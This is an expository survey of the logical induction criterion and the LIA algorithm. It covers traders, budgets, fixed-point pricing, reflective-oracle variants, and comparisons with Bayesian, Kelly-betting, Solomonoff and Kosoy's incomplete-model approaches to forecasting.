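The criterion covers only efficiently computable traders, those whose strategy for day n can be written down in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially in n. A trader with a limit of n³ steps, for instance, would have 1,000 steps on day 10 and a million on day 100. Different traders can have different polynomial limits. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this definition largely for mathematical convenience. A stricter limit, such as one proportional to n², would allow faster inductors but make them "dumber".

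This limit restricts the patterns that a trader can use, but any particular fact can still be written into its program. For example, the program can contain the 87,653rd digit of π from the start, since storing one digit takes a fixed amount of space. It can't store an endless supply of such facts, so a strategy that needs a new, very remote digit every day has to compute them, and may not have time.

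### Exploitation

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above.

Suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process releases the sentence on day 20, the trader's lowest possible net worth comes on day 19, when it has spent $9.50 and its shares are worthless in some plausible worlds. From day 20 onwards, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by 50 cents for each day it has traded, or $500 by day 1,000. Its net worth never falls below −$9.50 and rises without limit, so it exploits the market.

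A trader can profit from buying sentences that have no proofs. Suppose that neither A nor B is provable, but "A or B" is. A trader buys 10 shares in A at 20 cents and 10 in B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the process releases "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world. The shares are then worth at least $10, and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can exploit it by repeating the purchase every day. In an early draft, Garrabrant and colleagues gave a simpler case, in which a sentence and its negation both cost 40 cents for ever. Every day, a trader can buy one share in each for a total of 80 cents, and the pair is always worth a dollar.

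If shares paid out only when somebody proved the sentence, the buyer of shares in A and B would never be paid. Valuing shares in plausible worlds makes it possible to penalise mutually inconsistent prices, even when no proof will ever show which of them is wrong.

The lower limit on net worth excludes traders that win by taking ever larger risks. Suppose that the price of a sentence keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents. One trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high price, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. It makes a profit on every round. But after each purchase there are plausible worlds in which the sentence is false, and in those worlds the trader's net worth is −$4, then −$38, then −$378. These losses grow without limit, so the trader does not exploit the market. A more cautious trader that never holds more than one share gains 20 cents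 a round and is never more than 40 cents down, so it does exploit the market.

The condition on profits is easier to satisfy, because the trader only has to do well in some plausible world. Suppose the price of an independent sentence falls towards zero, and the trader buys one share at 50 cents, one at 25, one at 12.5, and so on. It never spends more than a dollar in total, and its net worth grows without limit in the worlds where the sentence is true, so this counts as exploitation even though nobody will ever pay the trader anything. Buying a share at a steady 50 cents every day would not count, because the losses are unlimited in the worlds where the sentence is false.

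The profit does not have to last, because a world in which the trader is rich on day n counts towards the total even if a proof rules it out on day n+1. This may seem harsh on the reasoner, who has not really lost anything. A natural defence is that, on day n, she had no proof that she would not have to pay.

### The criterion

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. Garrabrant and colleagues call a market that satisfies the criterion a logical inductor.

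The criterion allows individual mistakes. A logical inductor may lose a bet to a bookie who has calculated the 87,653rd digit of π. It would fail the criterion only if it mispriced the digit for ever, because a trader who had stored the digit could then keep profiting from the error. A logical inductor still satisfies the criterion even if all its prices are changed on any finite number of days.

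Mistakes that follow a pattern can prevent a market from being a logical inductor. Suppose again that a program can output 0 or 1 but not both, and that it takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs. On day n, the market gives 100 per cent both to "the output on input n is 0" and to "the output on input n is 1", and it corrects these prices only when the program finishes. Gaifman's condition would allow this. But a trader could sell a share in each sentence every day for a total of 2 dollars, and the pair can never be worth more than that. Once the deductive process shows that the two outputs can't both be right, the trader has made at least a dollar on that day's sale. The trader's net worth never falls below zero and has no upper limit, so the market is not a logical inductor.

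### Why trades must be continuous

A trader's orders depend on today's prices, but the reasoner must take those orders into account when she sets the prices, so that traders can't take advantage of them. This circularity could leave her with no acceptable price.

The difficulty is clearest for a sentence about its own price. A language that can describe computer programs can describe the program that calculates the market's prices. The method Gödel used to construct his unprovable sentence then produces a sentence in that language that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth a dollar. Otherwise, it is false and a share is worth nothing.

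A trader with a hard threshold might buy one share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any other price. At 49 cents it buys, and gains 51 cents if the share pays out $1. At 50 cents it sells, and gains 50 cents if the share pays nothing. No price clears the market, because this trader buys or sells at every price, and the reasoner can lose at least 50 cents whatever price it sets.

There is a sentence like this for every day. A trader could bet on one, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then bet on another, without ever risking more than a dollar. This trader would exploit every market, so no market could satisfy the criterion if the definition allowed such traders. The argument is much like the diagonal argument about snow.

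Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to be continuous in the prices, so that they cannot jump when a price changes very slightly. The formulas can use addition, multiplication, maximums and the expression 1/max(1, x), all of which are continuous. The paper also shows how to replace a hard threshold with a steep slope. Suppose a trader buys one share at 49 cents or less, sells one at 51 cents or more, and in between buys (0.50 − p)/0.01 shares at price p. At 49.9 cents it buys a tenth of a share and gains about 5 cents. At exactly 50 cents the sentence is false and the trader would gain by selling, but its order is zero.

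A steeper slope would not change this. As in defensive forecasting, a continuous trader who buys at one price and sells at another makes no trade at some price in between. That price may not be exactly 50 cents, and a real market has many traders and many sentences. But Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if there is one such sentence for each day, a logical inductor's prices for them converge to 50 cents, or to whatever threshold the sentences use.

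They illustrate this with a friend who owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at exactly 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability is above 80 per cent, which makes the claim false. If you become confident that it is false, your probability is below 80 per cent, which makes it true. The only stable response is to stay so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will measure a probability above or below it. A logical inductor does the same with a sequence of such sentences, and the proportion of them that are true keeps returning to about 80 per cent.

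Continuity in effect limits how precisely traders can read prices. Someone who traded at a hard threshold could still make money from a logical inductor on these sentences every day, so the restriction does exclude a profitable strategy. This concession seems reasonable, since no choice of prices could have prevented those profits.

### Bookies and tests

The criterion takes from the Dutch book tradition the idea that probabilities are prices at which a reasoner must trade, and that a reasoner whom others can exploit is reasoning badly. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Hacking and a 1990 paper by the philosopher Ellery Eells with calling for a weaker version that a limited reasoner could satisfy. They also drew on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's argument that any account of logical uncertainty must consider how hard things are to compute.

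This standard is weaker than de Finetti's in two ways. The bookie's strategy must be efficiently computable, and a reasoner can take a single certain loss without failing. The mathematician who priced geometrization above Poincaré took one such loss, but she would fail the new test only if she kept offering prices like these, on this pair or on an endless series of similar pairs that an efficient trader could identify.

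The rest of the criterion resembles the performance standard for forecasters. The traders are a fixed class of tests, applied to the prices the reasoner actually posts and the proofs that actually arrive. The upper limit on a trader's profits has to hold in all plausible worlds at once, however improbable the reasoner considers some of them. A Bayesian would instead average each trader's profits over a prior, so large profits in very improbable worlds might hardly matter.

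Unlike the experts in a regret bound, who must each make a forecast in every round, a trader can specialise in one kind of error and ignore everything else. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is a large part of why the approach works, since many traders that each exploit one simple inconsistency can together enforce quite complicated relationships between prices. A 2012 paper by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock used a similar market to learn to bet on events, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as extending that work to every sentence of a formal language.

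The criterion is also less specific than a regret bound, which gives a number for the worst possible shortfall. A logical inductor's losses to any one trader must have a limit if the trader's own risk is limited, but the definition sets no size for that limit and no deadline by which the losses must stop growing.

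## The algorithm that meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the criterion can be met with an algorithm, LIA, which produces a logical inductor for any deductive process. LIA simulates an economy using three subroutines. Budgeter limits what each efficient trader can lose, TradingFirm combines the traders' orders into those of one large firm, and MarketMaker sets each day's prices so that the firm gains almost nothing. An efficient trader that could exploit these prices would make the firm rich, which MarketMaker prevents, so no efficient trader can exploit them.

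### A list of every efficient trader

LIA needs a list that includes every efficiently computable trader. No general method can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard trick of pairing every program with every polynomial that has whole-number coefficients. Each pair defines a trader. On day n, LIA runs the program for at most f(n) steps, where f is the polynomial. If the program finishes in time and outputs a valid set of orders, the trader places them. Otherwise it does nothing that day.

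Suppose a program needs n³ steps on day n. If it is paired with the polynomial time limit 2n², it finishes in time to trade only on days 1 and 2, but if it is paired with n³, it trades every day. Every pair gives an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears in the list of pairs, usually many times. LIA goes through the pairs in a fixed order, so each trader has a number k.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, describes the polynomial limit as not crucial to the definition. The construction would work with any computable list of traders. But every computable market could be exploited by some computable trader. A trader with enough time could run the market's program, find out the day's prices in advance, and profit from sentences such as "my price today is below 50 cents".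 The continuity rule would not prevent this, because the trader's orders would be fixed numbers that don't depend on the announced prices.

### Limiting each trader's losses

Some traders on the list take unlimited risks. If LIA added everyone's orders together, these traders' losses could outweigh another trader's profits. Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and returns a modified trader whose net worth never falls below −b in any plausible world.

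Each day, Budgeter considers every plausible world W. Let F be the trader's funds in W, which are b plus its net worth there so far. Let L be the amount that today's orders would lose if W turned out to be right. Budgeter multiplies all of the day's orders by the smallest value, over the plausible worlds, of

1 / max(1, L/F)

If the trader can afford its losses in every plausible world, this factor is 1 and the orders stay as they are.

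Suppose a trader with a budget of $2 has bought two shares in A at 50 cents each. It now tries to buy four shares in B, also at 50 cents each, and nothing proved so far bears on either sentence. In worlds where both sentences are false, the trader has $1 left and would lose $2 on B, so the factor is 1/2. In worlds where A is true and B is false, it has $3 and would lose $2 on B, so the factor is 1. Budgeter uses the smaller factor, so the trader buys only two shares in B. If both sentences turn out to be false, the trader loses $2 in total, which is its whole budget.

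From the next day on, Budgeter cancels all of this trader's orders, even if somebody later proves A. It stops a trader permanently once the trader's original, unscaled orders would have lost b dollars or more in some world that was plausible at the time. Here they would have lost $3.

The loss L depends on prices that LIA has not yet set, so the scaling factor is a formula in those prices. Traders may use the expression 1/max(1, x) in their formulas, so the scaled orders are still legitimate and continuous. The calculation is also finite, because only the truth values of the traded sentences affect it.

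Budgeter does not change a trader's trades if the trader's losses always stay below b dollars. A trader that exploits the market has, by definition, some limit on its losses, so a large enough budget does not affect it.

### Adding the traders together

Nobody can say in advance how large a budget a given trader will need. TradingFirm therefore includes a copy of every trader with every whole-dollar budget. If B(k, b) stands for the day's orders from the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars, the firm's orders are

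Σ 2^(−k−b) × B(k, b)

where the sum runs over all k and b from 1 upwards. For example, the copy of trader 3 with a $4 budget has a weight of 2^(−7), so the firm buys one share for every 128 that this copy orders. The weights look much like a prior over traders.

These weights limit what the firm can lose. A copy with a budget of b dollars loses at most b, so all the copies of trader k together cost the firm at most

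2^(−k) × (1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + …) = 2^(−k) × 2

dollars. Adding this up over all the traders gives a total of $2.

The sum has infinitely many terms, but TradingFirm can reduce it to a finite one. Trader k starts trading only on day k, so the sum on day n includes at most n traders. TradingFirm calculates a number C that is more than any of these traders could have lost so far, whatever the prices. All copies with budgets above C place their trader's original orders, so TradingFirm can treat them as a single copy with weight 2^(−k−C). If no budget changes trader k's orders, the weights of all its copies add up to 2^(−k), which is 1/2 for trader 1 and 1/4 for trader 2.

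### Finding the prices

TradingFirm's output is a set of formulas that give the number of shares the firm would buy or sell at any prices. MarketMaker has to find prices at which these orders cannot make money. The proof that such prices exist uses a price-adjustment map. Given a list of prices V, the map replaces the price V(φ) of each sentence φ with

max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(φ)))

where T(φ) is the number of φ shares that the firm would buy at the prices V. This is the price rule from defensive forecasting, applied to many sentences at once. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding a number of shares to a price is odd. It does no harm, because the proof depends only on which prices the map leaves unchanged.

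At such a fixed point, the firm places no order for a sentence, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0. It therefore makes no profit that day in any world, including the contradictory ones, a result called the fixed-point lemma.

A fixed point exists because, as the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved, any continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The possible prices of m sentences form an m-dimensional cube, and the map is continuous because the traders' orders are. Defensive forecasting needed only the single-price case.

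The demand for one sentence can depend on the price of another, so MarketMaker can't set the prices one at a time. Suppose one trader orders 1 − a − c shares each of a sentence and its negation, where a is the price of the sentence and c is the price of its negation. This trader buys both when their prices add up to less than a dollar and sells both when they add up to more. Another trader orders 0.7 − a shares of the sentence and never trades the negation. The only fixed point is a = 0.7 and c = 0.3. The negation gets a sensible price even though neither trader uses an estimate of its probability.

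A computer cannot always write down a fixed point exactly. If the firm's order at price p is 0.5 − p², the fixed point is the square root of 0.5, or 0.7071…, which no fraction equals. MarketMaker therefore accepts any list of fractions at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in every world. Some list must qualify, because the largest possible gain is zero or less at the exact fixed point and changes continuously with the prices, so it stays below 2^(−n) at fractions close enough to that point. In the example, the limit on day 10 is about a tenth of a cent. At a price of 0.71 the firm would sell, and would gain almost 0.3 cents if the sentence were false, so MarketMaker rejects that price, but it would accept 0.707.

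MarketMaker finds its prices by brute force, going through all the finite lists of fractions in a fixed order and taking the first one that passes. Each test is finite because, if the orders mention m sentences, MarketMaker only has to check the 2^m combinations of true and false for those sentences. Even so, pricing ten sentences to the nearest cent allows about 10^20 lists, and MarketMaker may have to check each one in 1,024 cases. Sentences the firm does not trade get a price of zero.

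### A day with two traders

Suppose that only two traders are active, that both trade the same sentence, and that their budgets do not restrict them. Trader 1 has a total weight of 1/2 and orders 0.9 − p shares at price p, so it buys below 90 cents and sells above. Trader 2 has a total weight of 1/4 and orders 0.3 − p shares. The firm's order is

1/2 × (0.9 − p) + 1/4 × (0.3 − p) = 0.525 − 0.75p

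which is zero when p = 0.7. At this price the 90-cent trader wants to buy 0.2 shares, and half of that is 0.1. The 30-cent trader wants to sell 0.4 shares, and a quarter of that is also 0.1. The two orders cancel, and the price is the average of 90 and 30 cents, with the 90-cent trader counting twice as much.

In this case MarketMaker could have found the price by applying the price-adjustment map repeatedly. Starting from 0.5, the map gives 0.65, then 0.6875, then about 0.697, approaching 0.7. But this method can fail. If the firm's order were 3 × (0.7 − p), the map would send a price of 1 to 0.1 and a price of 0.1 back to 1, forever. Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that a fixed point exists, so MarketMaker searches for one.

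MarketMaker doesn't use the deductive process at all. Proofs affect the prices only through the traders' orders and through Budgeter, which stops considering a world once a proof rules it out. To see the effect of the budgets, suppose that the process has already released the sentence and that the two traders repeat their offers every day. At 70 cents, the 30-cent trader loses 12 cents a day in every plausible world. After eight days, its copy with a $1 budget has 4 cents left. Budgeter cuts that copy's orders on the ninth day and cancels them from the tenth. The copy had half of the 30-cent trader's weight, so the firm's order is now

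1/2 × (0.9 − p) + 1/8 × (0.3 − p)

and the price rises to 78 cents. The copy with a $2 budget runs out next, and the price keeps climbing towards 90 cents. A trader that buys at any price below a dollar could push it higher still. Since the sentence has been proved, such a trader risks nothing in any plausible world, and Budgeter lets all its orders through.

Two traders are easy to follow by hand, but with thousands trading related sentences, it would be hard to say why a price had moved. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

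### Why no efficient trader can exploit LIA

LIA repeats these steps every day. TradingFirm uses the earlier prices to write the firm's orders as formulas, and MarketMaker uses the formulas to set the new prices. The proof that no efficient trader exploits the resulting prices has two steps.

The first step shows that if any efficient trader exploited LIA's prices, the firm would exploit them too. Suppose that trader k does so. The firm ignores its orders before day k, but this changes the trader's net worth by a limited amount, so it would still exploit the market after a late start. Its losses have a limit, so there is some budget b that never restricts it. Let V be the net worth, in some plausible world, of the copy with that budget. The rest of the firm can lose at most $2, so the firm's net worth in the same world is at least

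2^(−k−b) × V − 2

dollars. There is no upper limit on V, so there is none on the firm's net worth either. The firm's losses are never more than $2, so it would exploit the market.

The second step shows that the firm cannot exploit LIA's prices. In any world, MarketMaker limits the firm's gain to 1/2 of a dollar on day 1, 1/4 on day 2, 1/8 on day 3 and so on, so the total is always below $1. It follows that no efficient trader exploits LIA's prices either, so LIA is a logical inductor.

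Together, the two limits also cap how much a single trader can win. Since 2^(−k−b) × V − 2 must be less than 1, V must be less than 3 × 2^(k+b). This cap comes from the algorithm, not the criterion. Suppose the trader that buys a share in "1+1=2" every day at 50 cents is fifth on the list, and the proof arrives on day 20. The trader would start on day 5 and risk $7.50 before the proof, so it would need a budget of $8. Its profit could then never reach 3 × 2^13, or $24,576. At 50 cents a day, it would make that much in about 49,000 days, so LIA could not leave the price at 50 cents for longer than that. With the same budget, each further place down the list doubles the cap, so for most traders it guarantees very little within any reasonable time.

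### Replacing the search with an oracle

LIA keeps the traders' formulas separate from the prices, so that MarketMaker can solve for the prices afterwards. The Alignment Forum post *bounded oracle induction* avoids this separation by using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what randomised programs will do, even programs that consult the oracle themselves. When asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

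The oracle can exist because its answers can be random. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer counts as wrong. The proof that such oracles exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's.

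A bounded oracle answers reliably only about programs that run within a time limit. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains why the limit has to cover a whole chain of calls to the oracle. If a program could get a longer limit with each call, it could eventually simulate any program.

In this version a world is a string of bits, and the prices come from a probability distribution over strings. The market draws a string on day t as follows:

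1. With probability 2^(−t−3), it tosses a fair coin for every bit and stops there.
2. Otherwise it draws a program at random, with shorter programs more likely, and a budget of b dollars with probability 2^(−b).
3. It runs the program to get a constraint on the bits, such as "bit 3 is 1 or bit 5 is 0".
4. It draws a string from its own distribution, restricted to the strings that satisfy the constraint.

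If the program runs out of time, gives an impossible constraint or may have exceeded its budget, the market ignores it and draws from the unrestricted distribution. The last step uses the distribution that the procedure is defining, which the oracle makes possible. Suppose that a program with probability 1/2 always requires a certain bit to be 1, another with probability 1/4 always requires it to be 0, and the remaining programs set no constraint. Leaving aside the coin tosses in step 1, the probability P that the bit is 1 satisfies P = 1/2 + P/4, so P = 2/3. Drawing a program at random replaces TradingFirm's weighted sum, and the oracle replaces MarketMaker's search.

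Trades take a different form than in ordinary logical induction but are nearly equivalent. Each day a trader spreads one dollar over the possible strings. If the true string is x, it gets back T(x)/P(x) dollars, where T(x) is the share of the dollar it put on x and P(x) is the market's probability for x. A trader that requires a constraint to which the market gives probability 1/4 gets back $4 if the constraint holds and nothing otherwise, the same return as spending the dollar on shares at 25 cents each. Selling shares is equivalent to betting on the negation. An ordinary logical induction trader can be rewritten in this form if it never risks more than $1 in a day and its formulas can be evaluated, not just written down, in polynomial time.

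A drawback of this payoff is that it does not reward honest bets. Suppose a trader gives a bit a 60 per cent chance of being 1 and the market gives it 50 per cent. Betting 60 cents on 1 and 40 cents on 0, in line with the trader's belief, would return $1.04 on average, while betting the whole dollar on 1 would return $1.20. We therefore can't infer a trader's beliefs from its bets, which the post calls slightly worrying.

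The post states three theorems that correspond to the lemmas about Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker, and leaves their proofs to a sequel. It also leaves open whether an oracle inductor has every desirable property of a logical inductor. Almost all the traders in the original proofs can be rewritten, but two of the proofs need new traders, and the post only conjectures that suitable ones exist. It also conjectures that the two kinds of inductor differ, with some inductors of each kind being exploitable by a trader of the other kind.

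### Whether every logical inductor is a market of traders

LIA is one way to produce a logical inductor, and there could be others that don't work like a market internally. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the prices of any logical inductor are still the prices of some market in which every efficient trader takes part.

The argument starts with a single trader that cannot exploit the given prices. A second trader, M, always places the opposite orders, so every purchase has a seller. If budgets didn't matter, this would work for any prices, but M loses whatever the first trader gains. If the first trader exploited the prices, M would eventually go bankrupt. Because the first trader cannot exploit them, its gains are limited, and M can keep trading forever with a large enough budget. The post then extends the argument to all efficient traders at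 once by having M oppose their combined orders.

This extension needs more care than the post gives it. The post requires the traders' total budget to be finite, which limits what they can lose together, but M's survival depends on what they can gain together. Suppose trader k has a weight of 2^(−k) and a highest profit of 4^k dollars. Each trader's profit is then bounded, but the weighted total may not be. One could repair the argument by choosing weights that depend on the prices, giving trader k a weight of 2^(−k)/(1 + G), where G is its highest profit in dollars. The weighted profits would then total less than $1. But G may not be computable, so the market would exist mathematically but perhaps not as a program.

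M itself also causes a problem. Its orders cancel everyone else's at all prices, so any prices would balance this market, not just the given ones. This seems easier to fix. For each sentence, M could order an extra number of shares equal to the given price minus the current price. The extra order is zero at the given prices, so it costs M nothing there, and it upsets the balance at other prices as long as M's budget does not restrict it.

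LIA works without a trader like M because its MarketMaker can take the other side of any remaining orders. According to the post, logical inductors differ only in how they set the traders' budgets and in what M does. They can still differ widely, since M can be almost any trader whose losses stay within a limit.

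## Weights on traders in place of a prior over worlds

Like a prior, LIA's starting weights are positive, add up to 1, and are fixed before the first proof arrives. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) describes a market in which weights like these behave exactly as a prior would. A logical inductor differs from that market.

### When betting agrees with Bayes' rule

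Suppose that Ann and Ben have $50 each and bet on whether an event will happen. Ann thinks it has a probability of 0.8, and Ben thinks 0.4. Each of them divides all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their beliefs. Ann puts $40 on yes and $10 on no, while Ben puts $20 on yes and $30 on no. With $60 of the $100 on yes, and the winning side sharing the whole pot, a bet that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents. The market's probability is therefore 0.6, the average of the two forecasts. With unequal fortunes it would be the weighted average

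p = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

where wᵢ is bettor i's share of the total wealth and pᵢ is that bettor's forecast.

If the event happens, Ann staked two thirds of the $60 bet on it, so she ends up with $66.67 and Ben with $33.33. For a Bayesian who initially thought Ann's and Ben's forecasts equally likely to be correct, Bayes' rule raises the probability of Ann's forecast to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6, which is also two thirds. If the event doesn't happen, Ann has $25 left, and Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.4, or one quarter. In both cases, each bettor's share of the money equals the Bayesian's probability for that bettor's forecast.

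A bettor who wanted the highest average winnings would put everything on one side, and a single loss would ruin her. Ann's bet instead maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, and so its long-run growth rate. This is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and random forecasts, and bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The price closely followed the observed frequency, although no bettor changed their forecast. After the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the distribution of wealth almost exactly matched the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from a uniform prior.

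This agreement depends on how people bet. In another simulation, where the bettors staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed much more volatile and tracked a frequency that weighted recent rounds more than old ones.

### Traders without forecasts

A trader in a logical inductor does not need to assign probabilities. For example, a trader that compares a sentence with its double negation uses only the fact that the two should have the same price. It has no forecast to include in an average, so the market instead finds prices as a fixed point at which all the orders balance.

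Suppose that one trader orders 0.8 − a shares in a sentence, where a is the sentence's price, and another orders 0.4 − c shares in the double negation, where c is the double negation's price. On their own, they would set prices of 80 and 40 cents. A third trader now orders c − a shares in the sentence and a − c in the double negation, so it buys the cheaper one and sells the dearer one. If all three have the same weight, the orders balance when

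0.8 − a + (c − a) = 0 and 0.4 − c + (a − c) = 0

The solution is about 67 cents for the sentence and 53 cents for the double negation. If the third trader had ten times the weight of the others, the prices would be about 61 and 59 cents.

At prices of 67 and 53 cents, the third trader gains about 1.8 cents a day from the other two in every plausible world. Suppose each trader has a budget of $1 and keeps making the same offers. The first trader loses about 9 cents a day in the worlds where the sentence is false, so it runs out of money in under two weeks, a few days before the second would. Both prices then settle at 40 cents. The sentence's price has fallen from 67 to 40 cents without any new proof, whereas a coherent Bayesian's probabilities would not have changed. In LIA, copies of the first trader with larger budgets would slow this down, but prices can still move just because some traders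 have been losing money.

A trader's weight reflects its place on the list and the size of its budget, not the probability that it is right. The hypotheses in a prior exclude one another, so they have to share a total probability of 1, but traders can all be right at the same time. For example, one might trade on the rule for double negation and another on the fact that about a tenth of the digits of π are 7s. A weight of 1/32 on the double-negation trader doesn't express any doubt about double negation.

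### Solomonoff induction

The best-known Bayesian method with a very broad prior is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It predicts a sequence of bits by considering every program that could have produced the sequence. In a simple version, a program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs count for more. The method discards each program whose output disagrees with the bits so far, and forecasts the next bit using the weights of the programs that remain.

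If a 100-bit program produces the sequence, the method's total logarithmic loss is at most ln(2^100), or about 69, by the same bound that applies to any Bayesian mixture. The method loses at least ln 2, or about 0.693, each time it gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can do this at most 100 times, however long the sequence is. No computer can carry out the method exactly, though, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever output its next bit.

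Garrabrant and colleagues see their algorithm as a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty. Both methods search through programs by brute force and reduce the influence of those that do badly. A logical inductor's limiting beliefs also dominate Solomonoff's distribution, which means they give every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's distribution gives it.

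Each of Solomonoff's programs has to predict every bit. The equivalent for mathematics would be a program that labels every sentence true or false, but because of undecidability, every such program mislabels some theorem or refutable sentence. The deductive process would eventually reveal the error, so a method that discarded programs after one mistake would end up discarding all of them. A trader that uses a single relation between sentences avoids this problem because it never has to bet on the rest of mathematics.

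### When no hypothesis is true

Bayesian forecasts converge to the truth if the truth lies within the prior's support. For a list of hypotheses, this means that one of them gives the true probabilities and has a positive weight w. On average, the Bayesian's total logarithmic loss is then at most ln(1/w) more than that of someone who knew the true probabilities. For a weight of 1/1,000, this is about 6.9. Because the bound holds over any number of days, the average extra loss per day must shrink towards zero, which brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities.

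Beygelzimer and colleagues consider assumptions of this kind too strong in many cases. Kosoy (2017) explains why in *Forecasting using incomplete models*. A Bayesian forecaster must compute the predictions of every hypothesis it considers, so it is more complex than any of them. If one of them is true, the world must be simpler than the forecaster. This fails in the diagonal argument, where the program that defeats a computable forecaster runs a copy of it. The program's output cannot be among the forecaster's hypotheses, because the forecaster would then have learned to predict it.

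A Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false still predicts almost as well as the best of them, but even the best may predict badly. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether successive digits of π are odd using only two hypotheses, one giving each digit a 90 per cent chance of being odd and the other 10 per cent. If there have been d more odd digits than even ones, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 9^d, which is about 3.5 billion when d = 10. If the digits keep behaving like fair coin tosses, as they seem to, d will reach +10 and −10 repeatedly. The forecaster will keep switching between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other, and its forecasts will almost always be close to 90 or 10 per cent.

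An efficient trader could make money from these forecasts by buying 0.4 − p shares in "the next digit is odd" whenever the price p is below 40 cents, and doing nothing otherwise. At a price of 10 cents, it pays 3 cents for 0.3 shares that are worth 15 cents on average. If the digits behave like coin tosses, its gains grow without limit while its losses stay bounded, so it exploits the market. The strategy works without assuming that half of the digits are odd, as long as clearly more than 40 per cent of the digits it bets on are.

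The proof that LIA satisfies the criterion does not assume that any trader is right about the world. It shows only that a trader with limited losses also has limited profits. A logical inductor can therefore learn that a forecast is too low even if no trader on the list has the correct probability. Its guarantee still depends on the class of traders, since a pattern that no efficient trader can detect may never affect the prices.

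### Kosoy's incomplete models

Kosoy turned this idea into a theory of forecasting in which a hypothesis can describe one feature of the world without specifying the rest. Her first example is a sequence of bits in which every second bit copies the one before it. The first bit of each pair can follow any rule, however complicated. A good forecaster should learn to predict the copied bits even if it never learns to predict the others.

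A Bayesian forecaster can fail to learn a pattern that one of its hypotheses describes correctly. Suppose that 90 per cent of the pairs are 00 and the rest are 11, in no predictable order. Under one hypothesis, the first bit is a fair coin toss and the second bit copies it. Under a rival hypothesis, each bit independently has a 90 per cent chance of being 0. The first hypothesis is right about the copying, but its average logarithmic loss is 0.693 per pair, compared with 0.650 for the rival, because the rival's advantage in predicting zeros outweighs its failure to predict the copying. After 1,000 pairs, of which 100 are 11, Bayes' rule has moved the odds in the rival's favour by a factor of about e^43. When a pair then begins with 1, the forecaster gives only a 10 per cent chance that the second bit is also 1, although it is certain to be.

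In this case it would be easy to add a third hypothesis that gets both features right. But that is impossible if the first bits follow a rule too complicated for any hypothesis on the list.

Kosoy's remedy is the incomplete model, a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The copying model contains every distribution in which the second bit of each pair is certain to match the first, however the first bits behave. The forecaster does not need a prior over these distributions.

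Another example is a noisy sensor with three possible readings. Three times in ten it gives a random reading, and otherwise it reports the real state. Each reading therefore has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the real state is, and the model contains all distributions that satisfy this condition.

Her main theorem is that, for any countable list of incomplete models, a single forecaster can learn all of them. If the true distribution belongs to a model on the list, the distance between the forecast and that model (updated on the observations so far) tends to zero with probability 1. Several models can be true of the same sequence, in which case the forecaster converges to each of them.

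The distance in the theorem can be chosen to depend mainly on the near future. In the copying example, the forecaster's probability that the next pair will match tends to 1, as does its probability for the pair any fixed number of places ahead. A Bayesian with a true hypothesis gets a stronger result, because her probability that *all* future pairs will match also tends to 1.

The proof uses a market with gamblers in place of traders. For each model and each small distance ε, there is a gambler who bets only when the forecast is more than ε away from the model. If the forecast gives one reading of the noisy sensor a probability of 0.02, the gambler can buy shares in that reading at 2 cents each. If the model is true, those shares are worth at least 10 cents each on average.

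If a forecast is some distance away from a convex set of distributions, there is a bet with a positive expected profit under every distribution in the set. Without convexity, there may be no such bet. For example, if the set contained only "certainly heads" and "certainly tails", a forecast of 50 per cent would be outside it, but any bet that won under one distribution would lose under the other.

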